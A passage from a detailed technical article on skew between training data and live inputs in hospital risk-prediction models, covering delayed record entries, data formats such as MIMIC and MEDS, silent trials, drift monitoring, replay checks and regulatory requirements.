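A developer who cannot reconstruct an input can leave it out, as in London's simpler model, or replace it with a more stable one, as Michigan did when it switched from medication orders to administrations. Ötles and colleagues recommend relying less on fields that change often. But these fields can still be useful, so the developer has to weigh the information lost against the skew avoided.

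Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a certain complication in the finished record. Their risk of death is 30%, and everyone else's is 5%. By prediction time, staff have recorded the complication for only some of the 100. A model trained on the extract predicts 30% for patients with a recorded complication and 5% for the rest. A model without this input predicts the average, 7.5%, for everyone. The table gives the expected sum of squared errors for all 1,000 patients.

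| | 20 of 100 recorded in time | 5 of 100 recorded in time |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the input and train on the extract | 68.75 | 69.69 |
| Drop the input | 69.38 | 69.38 |
| Keep the input and train on the as-of view | 68.34 | 69.12 |

Keeping the skewed input is better than dropping it when 20 complications are recorded in time, but worse when only 5 are; the break-even point is 10. Training on the as-of view is best in both cases, because the model then assigns patients without a recorded complication a risk of about 7% instead of 5%, and can still identify the few patients with one.

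This assumes that patients with early entries have the same risk as the other patients with the complication. If staff record the most severe cases first, the input is more useful than the table shows. The differences are small here because the model has only one input and most patients don't have the complication. A developer would need at least a sample of live data to know how many entries arrive in time. Testing on the extract alone would always favor keeping the input.

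### Simulating delays in training

If the as-of view is not available, a developer can imitate it by hiding entries that would probably have been late. The developer first measures the delays in current live data, separately for each kind of entry. For each training row, a program then adds a delay, drawn at random from those measured for that kind of entry, to each entry's event time and hides the entry if the resulting time is after the prediction time.

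A single fixed delay is easier to simulate but can be badly wrong. *Spirometry documentation gaps and reporting delays in a COPD reporting system*, a study of reports on chronic lung disease, found a median delay of 19 days between the visit and data entry. After 30 days, 27% of the records were still missing, and the slowest 1% took more than 264 days. In one month, staff entered 160 records with a median delay of 162.5 days, probably in batches. Hospital entries usually arrive much faster, but nurses also chart in batches. A realistic simulation would therefore delay a whole round of vital signs together and use longer delays during emergencies.

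For form fields without reliable times, the program can hide a share of the entries instead. In London, the preassessment and booking data were roughly 90% complete in the extract and 50% complete live. Hiding about 44% of the completed entries would match the live share of blanks. But hiding entries at random would not reproduce which patients had blank forms, and patients assessed late may differ from the others.

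Simulation also cannot restore missing information. In the earlier lactate example, training with 400 results hidden would raise the predicted risk for patients without a result from 2% to 2.8%, which is correct on average but far too low for the 400 whose results are pending. An input for "sample taken, result pending" would let the model separate them from patients who never had the test. Simulated delays would also provide training examples of pending items, which the model that Chung and colleagues tested did not have.

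No published study appears to have trained a hospital risk score with simulated delays and compared it in live use with one trained on complete records. The closest evidence comes from related studies. The German models that lost little accuracy had trained partly on incomplete records, but the study did not compare them with models trained only on complete ones. *A study of the transferability of influenza case detection systems* tested how delays affect systems that detect influenza from emergency department notes. At one of its two health systems, complete notes were available on the same day for 35% of visits and by the next day for 90%. Over that day, the performance of the system built there rose from 0.74 to 0.92. This shows that delays can greatly affect performance, but not that training with simulated delays would help.

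### What research formats preserve

Researchers who use public datasets or common formats depend on the times that those formats keep.

| Format or dataset | When it happened | When it reached the record | Overwritten values |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III, laboratory results | Yes | No | No |
| MIMIC-IV, laboratory results | Yes | Yes | No |
| OMOP, measurements | Yes | No standard field | No |
| MEDS | Yes | No standard field | No |

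MIMIC's *The labevents table* states that the time recorded for a laboratory result in MIMIC-III is when staff took the sample, not when they could see the value. According to MIMIC's list of changes, MIMIC-IV added storetime, the time the result became available, to this table. A study of MIMIC-III therefore can't filter laboratory results by availability. It could only simulate availability times by adding typical delays from MIMIC-IV, which comes from the same hospital, to the sample times.

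Storetime can come before charttime, according to MIMIC's *Patient identifiers*. For example, a nurse may assess a patient's consciousness at 03:50 and chart it under 04:00. A score at 03:55 could have used this observation, so a filter on storetime rightly keeps it. But a program that calculates the time since the last observation from charttime would return minus five minutes.

OMOP's standard measurement table has fields for the date and time of a measurement, but none for when the result reached the record. Converting data to OMOP can also change the times. For example, reprodICU's conversion moves diagnosis times to the end of each intensive care stay.

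The Medical Event Data Standard, or MEDS, is a newer format designed for training models. Each row of its main table records a patient, the time a measurement occurred, a code and, if there is one, a numeric value. The standard defines a prediction time for each training example and allows the model to use all events that occurred at or before it. Under this rule, the thyroid result from MIMIC-IV would be an input to a prediction made about four hours before the laboratory stored the result.

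MEDS permits extra columns, so a hospital could add the entry time, but the developer would then have to write a filter that uses it. Putting the entry time in the main time column would make the standard filter work, but the model would no longer have the time of the blood draw, which the developer still needs for outcomes.

A MEDS tutorial on converting part of MIMIC-IV drops the entry time (storetime) of bedside observations and keeps only charttime, although the source has both. The stated reason is that charttime is closest to when the data were recorded, but MIMIC's own guide describes storetime that way. The tutorial says the choice needs further investigation. It is more careful in leaving out the length of the intensive care stay, which nobody knows on admission, and in dating procedure codes to the last second of the day, because the source has no time for them. Dating the codes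 this way fails if a coder adds them after discharge.

OHDSI (2026) lists ready-made programs that convert OMOP, FHIR, MIMIC-IV and other sources to MEDS. A FHIR result may have an "issued" time, but MEDS does not require a converter to keep it. In OMOP data, the entry time is usually lost before conversion.

### Models pretrained on health records

The loss of entry times matters especially for models that learn from whole patient histories. Developers train such a model to predict the next entry in a patient's timeline, then use it for many tasks. *High-Fidelity Longitudinal Patient Simulation Using Real-World Data* (2026) describes one from the University of Tokyo Hospital, trained on 469 million timeline entries from 373,890 patients between 2011 and 2023.

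If such a timeline is sorted by event time, some entries will be in a different order from the one in which hospital staff learned of them. Suppose a nurse draws blood for a lactate test at 07:40 and gives an antibiotic at 08:10, and the laboratory reports a high lactate at 08:35. The timeline lists the high lactate at 07:40, before the antibiotic, so the model may learn to predict the antibiotic from a result that the doctor did not have when ordering it. When run live at 08:20, the model would receive the antibiotic without the lactate result, a combination that is rarer in the training data than on the ward.

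A developer who adapts the model to a particular risk score can use as-of data for that step, but the model has already learned from records in event-time order. How much this affects live accuracy is unknown. The error could carry over to every task hospitals use the model for, whereas a fault in an ordinary risk score affects only that score.

The Tokyo team extracted its records from HL7 messages, which hospital systems use to notify each other of orders and results. A laboratory that corrects a result normally sends a new message with its own timestamp. An archive of every message would therefore be a good basis for an as-of view, as long as the developer used each message's timestamp as well as the time of the event.

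MIT Jameel Clinic's *Health AI has a standards problem* explains that MEDS assumes each hospital will train its own model instead of importing one. This makes missing entry times easier to recover, because a hospital can get them from its own source systems, while a researcher with a public dataset has only the times included in it.

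## Detecting skew before launch and in live use

Preparing the training data carefully reduces skew but cannot prevent all of it, because a software update or a renamed drug can change the live inputs at any time. Hospitals can look for such changes in several ways, listed from fastest to slowest.

| Check | Earliest result | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Feed alarms | Minutes | The current data feed with its usual state |
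| Distribution tests | Days | The mix of values in two sets of records |
| Replay | About a month after discharge | Two versions of the same patient's inputs |
| Outcome monitoring | Days to years | Scores with what happened to the patients |

Replay is the only check that measures skew directly, because it compares inputs for the same patient and prediction time. The faster checks can still catch a broken feed weeks earlier. A hospital can start all four checks during a silent trial, before any clinician relies on a score.

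### What to log in a silent trial

In a silent trial, the model scores current patients but clinicians do not see the results. Corbin and colleagues consider this especially useful when the training and live data come from different sources, because it shows whether the team has connected the data correctly. It can also expose a mistake in how patients were selected, such as an exclusion rule that depends on information that only becomes available after the prediction. The faults can be simple. In a silent trial of an ultrasound model, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues traced most of a fall in AUROC from 0.90 to 0.50 to a difference in image file format (*The silent trial*, 2022).

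*Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* describes silent-trial evidence as a comparison of the model's outputs with patients' outcomes or another reference standard. To find skew, a hospital also needs the inputs behind each score. Stanford's DEPLOYR system saves them in a database along with the score, the patient's identifiers and the relevant times. A separate program later adds the outcome. For a readmission model, for example, it uses the identifier and discharge time to check whether the patient returned within 30 days.

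A hospital should log the versions of both the model and the code, though the description of DEPLOYR does not mention saving either. Suppose a programmer corrects the mapping of ward names on March 10, and a replay in May shows that ward locations disagreed on 4% of patient-days in March. If the log includes the code version, the developer can see that every disagreement came before the correction. Otherwise, the developer may spend days looking for a fault that has already been fixed.

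| What to log | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Patient, stay and prediction time | Stay 1047, March 3, 08:00 | Find the same case in a later extract |
| Raw entries and their times | Potassium 3.9, drawn 06:10, filed 07:05 | Show what the live query returned |
| Model inputs | Potassium in highest fifth: no | Compare with the training inputs |
| Score | 0.12 | Measure the effect of any difference |
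| Versions of model, code and mappings | Model 2.1, code 5.4 | Date a fault or a correction |
| Errors and skipped patients | Medication query timed out | Distinguish a failed query from an empty record |

*Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (2025) also recommends logging errors and the system's state, with synchronized timestamps. Suppose the record system's clock runs five minutes ahead of the scoring server's. A result filed at 07:57 by the server's clock will be stamped 08:02 in the record. The 08:00 score could have used it, but a developer who filtered the extract by entry time would leave it out.

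### How long to run the trial

The Stanford trial lasted five weeks and included 18,982 patients with orders for blood counts alone. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a six-month silent trial at London's Great Ormond Street Hospital, in which a model predicted the length of stay for 1,052 admissions. The researchers grouped the results by month, so each estimate used about 175 admissions.

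Checking the inputs takes much less time than measuring accuracy. If a fault affects 1% of patients, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Michigan's live system covered about 75 new stays a day, so it would reach 300 in four days. Accuracy can only be measured with enough patients who have the predicted event. Michigan's full year included 188 infections, and the 95% interval for its AUROC was still 0.737 to 0.801. A three-month trial would have included about 47 infections, and its interval would have been roughly twice as wide, far too wide to detect a loss of 0.016.

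A short trial can also miss faults that depend on the calendar. A trial that runs only from Monday to Friday will not show what happens when the reporting database skips its Sunday load, and one that ends in September will miss the annual update of diagnosis codes in October. Four weeks would be a reasonable minimum for testing the inputs of a daily score in a large hospital. If the last patients go home two weeks after the trial ends and their records then take a month to settle, the complete replay will be ready about ten weeks after the trial starts.

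Silent trials have no standard design. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 studies published from 2015 to 2025 and no formal guidelines. Nearly all reported technical measures such as AUROC, but far fewer checked the model's outputs against what was clinically true at the site. Tikhomirov, the review's corresponding author, called the lack of guidance "concerning" (Adelaide University, *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*, 2026). CANAIRI, an international group introduced by McCradden, London and colleagues in *Artificial Intelligence, in context* (2025), is working on guidance.

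Corbin and colleagues recommend using a model's accuracy in the silent trial, rather than its accuracy on past records, to decide whether to launch it. This protects patients from a model that is accurate only on past records. But if the result is disappointing, the hospital cannot tell from accuracy alone whether to repair the data feed or retrain the model.

### Alarms on the data feed

A feed alarm checks whether the data are arriving as usual. It does not need outcomes or a later extract, and it can run before each score is calculated.

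One alarm measures the age of the newest entry from each source. It should calculate age from when the entry reached the scoring system rather than from the charted time, because a nurse can enter an old temperature late or round the time of a new one. It should also use entries from the whole hospital, since a single patient may have no new laboratory results for good reasons.

How long a data source can go without new entries before an alarm goes off should depend on how often entries normally arrive. If the laboratory sends an average of 30 results an hour, and they arrive independently, the probability of an hour without any is e^−30, which is practically zero. For a source that averages two entries an hour, the probability is e^−2, or 14%, so an alarm after one empty hour would go off about three times a day by chance. Six empty hours in a row have a probability of only e^−12, or 0.0006%.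 Real entries arrive in batches and slow down at night, so a hospital should set the limits from several weeks of its own data.

A second alarm measures completeness, the share of scored patients who have a value in each field. Suppose a hospital has 20 wards of equal size and 95% of patients normally have a recent heart rate. If the connection to one ward's monitors fails, the hospital's figure drops only to about 90%, but the ward's figure drops to zero. So the alarm should check each ward separately. It should also compare each ward's figure with the same hour on earlier days, because a ward may normally have few new temperatures at 07:00, before the morning round.

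Unknown codes need an alarm because a model built from yes-or-no questions treats a drug missing from the mapping as one the patient never received. Suppose the live program normally fails to recognize 20 of 10,000 drug entries a day, and this rises to 900 after a software update. A list of the most common unknown names would probably show the cause. The alarm cannot detect a known code whose meaning has changed, such as a reused payment-group number.

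The last alarm is for failed runs, such as those on 10 of the 356 days at Michigan. A crashed program cannot send an alert, so a separate program should compare the number of new scores with the hospital census. The hospital must also decide what clinicians see when a run fails. If yesterday's score stays on the screen without a date, a doctor may mistake it for today's. *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* recommends a consistent, documented fallback, which could be as simple as displaying "no score since 08:00 yesterday".

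Staff may notice faults that these alarms miss. Warning signs listed in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, include calls to the IT department, unusual processing times and clusters of cases in which clinicians overrule the model. The framework recommends regular reviews, perhaps weekly or monthly, and extra ones after incidents or software updates.

All of these alarms take their baseline from the live feed, so they miss a fault that has been there since the first day, such as weights in pounds. To find it, someone has to compare the live values with the training extract.

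### The population stability index

A common way to compare two sets of values is the population stability index, which banks use to monitor credit scores. The analyst divides the values into groups, such as "present" and "missing" or the fifths of a laboratory test's range. For each group, let e be its share of the training extract and l its share of the live data. The index is the sum over all groups of:

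(l − e) × ln(l / e)

If the shares are the same, the index is zero. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means little change and a value above 0.25 means a large change.

Suppose a field is 90% complete in the training extract but only 50% complete live, roughly the situation with the preassessment forms in London. The index is:

(0.50 − 0.90) × ln(0.50 / 0.90) + (0.50 − 0.10) × ln(0.50 / 0.10) = 0.24 + 0.64 = 0.88

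A unit error can push the population stability index far above the limit. For example, if the heaviest fifth of patients in the extract weigh more than 95 kilograms, a live feed in pounds will put everybody over 43 kilograms in that group. With 96% of live patients there and 1% in each of the other four groups, the index is 3.5.

The index can also miss large errors. Suppose the training extract records "yes" for an input in 40 of 100 patients, and the live feed records the wrong value for 20 of the 100.

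| | Live: yes | Live: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extract: yes | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Extract: no | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

Both versions have 40 patients with "yes", so the index is zero even though 20% of the inputs are wrong. This could happen if a programmer swapped the codes of two wards of equal size. Every patient on those wards would have the wrong location, but the number of patients recorded on each ward would not change.

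Errors in rare inputs are also hard to detect, because they barely change the index. If 1% of patients in the extract are on a certain drug and the live feed loses half of these entries, the share falls to 0.5% and the index is only 0.0035. A model with thousands of drug inputs, like Michigan's, could have many such faults without the index for any input coming near the usual limit.

The index rises by chance in small samples. When nothing has changed and the training extract is large, the expected value of the index is about the number of groups minus one, divided by the number of live patients. With five groups, that is 0.1 for 40 patients and 0.01 for 400, so a small ward could reach the limit without any real change.

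Significance tests have a similar problem when a model has many inputs. At the usual 5% level, testing each of Michigan's 8,070 inputs would give about 400 false alarms. Ötles and colleagues compared warehouse data from two successive years at a much stricter level, using one random day from each stay. They found significant differences in 116 inputs, including 38 for current medications and 30 for ward locations. Both years' data came through the same route, so these differences were drift. The team attributed many of them to the pandemic, when the hospital opened new units for COVID-19 patients.

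The choice of records to compare matters more than the choice of statistical test. Comparing this month's live data with last month's can reveal drift or a new fault. Comparing live data with an old extract cannot separate drift from skew. Only a comparison with a new extract for the same patients and times removes drift. That extract also lets an analyst compare records patient by patient and find errors such as swapped wards.

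### Monitoring for shifts without outcomes

More elaborate methods compare many inputs at once. Fernández-Narro and colleagues measured how much the data in MIMIC-IV differed between each pair of years, then plotted the years as points, with similar years close together. They used this map to find the break where the diagnosis codes changed, without measuring any model's accuracy. The evidence that such maps predict a loss of accuracy is limited, because the study had only 12 yearly points and one major break. Dates in MIMIC-IV are also approximate, so an admission may be assigned to the wrong year.

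In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment of Clinical AI Models*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) tested a way to detect, without waiting for outcomes, shifts that could harm a model for predicting death. Using records from general medicine wards at seven Toronto hospitals, they detected shifts related to patient demographics, hospital type, admission source and laboratory tests.

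Neither study could separate skew from drift, because both used only archived records. Either method could also monitor a live feed, but it would react to a new fault and a new kind of patient in much the same way.

The simplest measure of this sort is the number of alerts. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024), a study from the company Dedalus, tested models for sepsis, delirium and acute kidney injury at two German hospitals. At one hospital, the sepsis model gave steadily more alerts even though sepsis did not become more common.

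| Year | Stays with sepsis | Stays with an alert | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1.67% | 11.86% | 0.963 |
| 2019 | 1.49% | 13.12% | 0.964 |
| 2020 | 1.24% | 14.65% | 0.955 |
| 2021 | 1.66% | 17.17% | 0.956 |

By 2021, staff would have received 45% more alerts for about the same number of sepsis cases, but the AUROC had hardly changed. The researchers think this was probably because patients' records contained more observations every year. At the other hospital, records also grew, but the share of stays with a sepsis alert remained at about 13%. So the cause is not certain, and a limit that suits one hospital may not suit another.

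The Dedalus study also used only past records, so it could not have detected skew. But a hospital can count alerts on the day they occur, and a sudden rise is a good reason to check the inputs.

### Replay as a routine

To replay a month of live scores, the developer extracts the same patients' data again through the training route and compares the two versions. Michigan did this once, for a study, but a hospital could repeat it every month and after every major software update:

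1. Wait until the records have settled, which at Michigan would mean about 30 days after discharge. A patient scored on March 1 who went home on March 20 would be ready on April 19.
2. Run the training code on the finished records for the logged prediction times.
3. Match each row with the live log and list the cases that appear in only one of them.
4. Count how often each input disagrees.
5. Calculate how much the disagreements change the scores.

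The right waiting time may differ between hospitals and kinds of data. Billing codes, for example, may need longer than vital signs. A developer can find the right time by extracting the same stays after 7, 30 and 90 days. If almost nothing changes between the last two extracts, 30 days is enough.

Step 3 checks whether the live system scores the same patients that the training rules would select. Suppose the live system scored 1,000 patients, the training rules select 950, and 920 patients are on both lists. The live system scored 80 patients whom the rules would exclude and missed 30 whom they would include. Discarding unmatched rows before the comparison would hide both groups.

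The developer then has to decide which disagreements to investigate. Ötles and colleagues sorted the inputs by how often their values disagreed and how large their weights were in the model. For a logistic regression with yes-or-no inputs, multiplying the two gives the average change in the sum of weights. The table uses invented figures.

| Input | Patient-days that disagree | Weight | Average change |
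|---|---|---|---|
| Marital status | 12% | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| Abnormal potassium flag | 6% | 0.30 | 0.018 |
| Antibiotic in past 90 days | 2% | 1.10 | 0.022 |
| Ward 7A | 0.5% | 0.40 | 0.002 |

Marital status differs most often between the two versions but hardly affects the score. The antibiotic input differs on only 2% of patient-days, but on each of those the estimated odds are wrong by a factor of three. For numerical inputs, the developer has to decide how large a difference counts as a mismatch, since a temperature of 37.0 in one version and 37.1 in the other rarely matters.

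More complex models have no single weight for each input. For these models, the developer can replace an input's live value with the extract's value, as in Michigan's swaps, and record how much the score changes. Unlike measuring a change in AUROC, this does not require outcomes. A random sample would often be enough. In a sample of 1,000 patient-days, an input whose live and extract values disagree 2% of the time will usually have a measured disagreement rate between 1% and 3%.

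Comparing individual alarms can also reveal skew that a chart of alarm counts would miss. Suppose the live scores and the replayed scores each produce 50 alarms, but only 35 are the same. Fifteen patients had an alarm on the ward that the training data would not have produced, and 15 others should have had one but did not.

A replay can also help separate differences in code from later changes in the record. If the log contains the raw entries the live system read, the developer can run the training code on them. If the live query returned everything the training code needs, the result approximates g_train(R(t), t), the input used to split skew into its two parts.

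That condition can fail. In the earlier potassium example, if the live query fetched only results since midnight, the log will be missing yesterday's test, and the developer may assume the result was entered late. The developer can check this against the entry time in the extract. If the laboratory filed the result yesterday, the query should have returned it.

Some disagreement is unavoidable because results arrive late. The silent trial can show how much is normal for each input. After launch, a jump in disagreement from 2% to 6% deserves attention. Replay cannot detect an error that both routes share. If the laboratory introduces a new assay code and neither mapping includes it, both versions will incorrectly show that no patient had the test.

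### Monitoring outcomes

Outcome monitoring is the only one of these checks that measures whether the model still predicts correctly, and it can reveal a problem nobody thought to look for. But it is slow. For patients discharged in March, a hospital cannot finish counting readmissions within 30 days until April 30, or deaths within 90 days until June 29. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) lists missing and delayed outcomes among the main difficulties in monitoring medical AI.

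Recorded outcomes can also change after the first count, as when a registry adds deaths at home or a coder adds sepsis to a bill. An analyst should count each month's outcomes after the same delay, such as 60 days after discharge. Otherwise the newest month will seem to have fewer cases. A new coding policy can change the recorded outcomes too. In the Dedalus study, predicted risks matched observed rates less consistently over the years for sepsis and delirium, but not for kidney injury. The researchers suspect this is because they identified sepsis and delirium from discharge codes and kidney injury from laboratory values.

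Outcomes become harder to interpret once clinicians act on the scores. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, of whom 40 would deteriorate without treatment. If doctors respond and prevent half of these cases, only 20 of the 100 deteriorate, and the positive predictive value falls from 40% to 20%. This happens even though the model has not become worse and its inputs may be correct. Corbin and colleagues warn that simply retraining a model on such data can do more harm than good, because the model may learn to classify the patients doctors saved as low-risk.

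One suggested remedy is random assignment, and DEPLOYR can withhold a randomly chosen share of scores. The outcomes of those patients show how well the model predicts when nobody responds to it. But if the hospital withheld 10% of 100 alarms a month, it would have only 10 such patients each month. If four of them deteriorated, the 95% interval for the positive predictive value would run from about 12% to 74%. After a year at the same rate, it would run from about 31% to 49%. Withholding a warning that might help a patient also raises an ethical problem, which a silent trial avoids because the hospital does not yet know whether the warnings are any good.

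### A year of monitoring in Amsterdam

In *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool*, Schinkel, Boerman and colleagues (2023) silently monitored a model that predicts whether a blood culture will grow bacteria, so that doctors can avoid unnecessary cultures. The model ran in the Epic system at Amsterdam UMC, a Dutch university hospital, from October 2021 to September 2022 and covered 3,035 emergency visits in which staff drew a culture.

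Each month, the team calculated the AUROC, the Brier score and a measure of precision, then plotted them on control charts, which have limits around the average based on the usual month-to-month variation. A point outside the limits suggests a change that is unlikely to be due to chance. The average AUROC was 0.78, within the range of 0.75 to 0.81 from earlier tests, and no month fell outside the limits. The charts showed a fall in the share of patients admitted to the hospital, so they could detect at least one real change.

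The stable AUROC is only somewhat reassuring because an average month had about 253 visits and 34 positive cultures. With samples that small, a standard formula predicts that chance alone would make a monthly AUROC vary between about 0.68 and 0.88. The observed values ranged from 0.68 to 0.86. A lasting loss of 0.05 could easily have stayed within the limits. The Brier score of 0.10 is not strong evidence either, since giving every patient the average risk of 13.4% would have scored 0.116.

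The study also used the last prediction from each emergency visit, made when the record was most complete. The model updated its prediction every 20 minutes and could start predicting with only 20% of the required vital signs and 20% of the laboratory results. The published accuracy does not apply to those early predictions, which are the most likely to be affected by late entries and would be the most useful to a doctor deciding whether to order a culture.

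Schinkel and colleagues could not separate skew from drift. Their charts compared live months with each other, so skew present from the start would have been part of the average. They did not re-extract the same patients' data through the training pipeline, and they could not have compared the inputs fully because the Epic module that ran the model did not store them. For example, the median creatinine was 106 in the live year and 85 in the training data, although the lower and upper quartiles were both lower in the live year. That could be a misprint, a real change in patients or a fault in the feed, and they could have identified the cause from a log of the inputs.

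Monitoring will be harder once doctors use the model. If they skip cultures for patients with low scores, the hospital can't check whether those scores were right.

Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, argue that hospitals should test separately for changes in data and for losses of accuracy. In Amsterdam, separate tests would have shown that admissions had changed while the AUROC stayed stable. But a test for changed data raises the same alarm whether the hospital is admitting a new kind of patient or a data feed has broken, so the hospital would still need a replay to tell which had happened.

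### When a vendor runs the model

The Amsterdam team had built its own model but ran it on Nebula, a module hosted by Epic. To protect patients' privacy, Nebula does not store inputs by default. The team collected some of the missing data from other sources until September 2022. After that, it could continue its accuracy charts but could not describe the patients. The team was waiting for Epic to change Nebula's settings to allow inputs to be stored.

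A hospital that buys a finished model usually has the patients' records, the outcomes and the scores, but the vendor has the training code and often keeps the weights secret. The hospital therefore needs the vendor's help more for some checks than for others.

| Check | What the hospital needs from the vendor |
|---|---|
| Feed alarms | A list of the inputs, and notice of failed runs and unknown codes |
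| Distribution tests | A summary of each input in the training data |
| Replay | The logged inputs, and the code or rules that produced the training data |
| Outcome monitoring | The scores and their times |

The vendor could support a replay without revealing the weights by providing a test service that scores inputs the hospital sends from its warehouse. The hospital could then compare these scores with the live scores for the same patients and times. The contract would need to cover how long the vendor stores inputs and how it announces new versions.

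If the vendor refuses, the hospital can still create artificial patients in a test copy of the record system. It could enter two patients who are identical except for a lactate result and compare their scores. If the scores match, the result may not be reaching the model, or the model may give lactate no weight, so the hospital would have to ask whether lactate is an input. This method can find a disconnected field or a wrong unit, but it can't show how late nurses enter data on a busy ward.

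### What the rules require

As of December 2026, none of the main American, European or British rules for clinical AI specifically requires anyone to compare live inputs with training inputs. Most call for monitoring in general terms and leave the method to the vendor or the hospital.

Since January 2025, certified health record software in the US has had to give users 31 facts about each predictive tool it offers. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these include what data the tool was trained on, how well it performs, and how the developer will maintain and monitor it. A hospital could use these facts to ask better questions, but a description of a monitoring plan does not show that the live inputs are correct.

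The federal health IT office (ONC) is now dropping the requirement for these "model cards" for decision support in its final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), according to *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026). ONC published the rule on October 28, and most of it takes effect on December 27, with some parts following on January 1. Hospitals can still ask for the same information in a contract, but vendors will no longer have to provide it for certification.

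The US Food and Drug Administration regulates some risk scores as medical devices. Dolin and colleagues cite a review that found only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the agency had a plan for surveillance after deployment. Many scores that hospitals build for their own use are never registered.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires providers of high-risk systems, which include much medical software, to collect and analyze data on the systems' performance throughout their lifetime. Hospitals that use such a system must monitor it and, if they control its automatic logs, keep those logs for at least six months. They must also make sure that any input data they control are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. This input-data requirement comes closest to a rule about skew, but a hospital could meet it without running a replay. These duties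 do not yet apply to AI in medical devices.

Since June 2025, manufacturers of medical devices in Great Britain have had to follow stricter rules on monitoring their devices after sale. English health organizations that introduce new software must also prepare a safety case under a standard called DCB0160. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a team that used results from a silent trial to prepare its safety case. The standard covers risks to patients from health software in general, so a hospital can include skew among those risks, but it is not required to measure skew in a particular way.

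The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, published guidance on AI with the Coalition for Health AI in September 2025. It recommends that hospitals test AI tools locally and continue to monitor their quality, but it is voluntary. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of research on AI after deployment, found many proposals for who should be responsible for monitoring but few studies of how organizations monitor, adapt or retire models.
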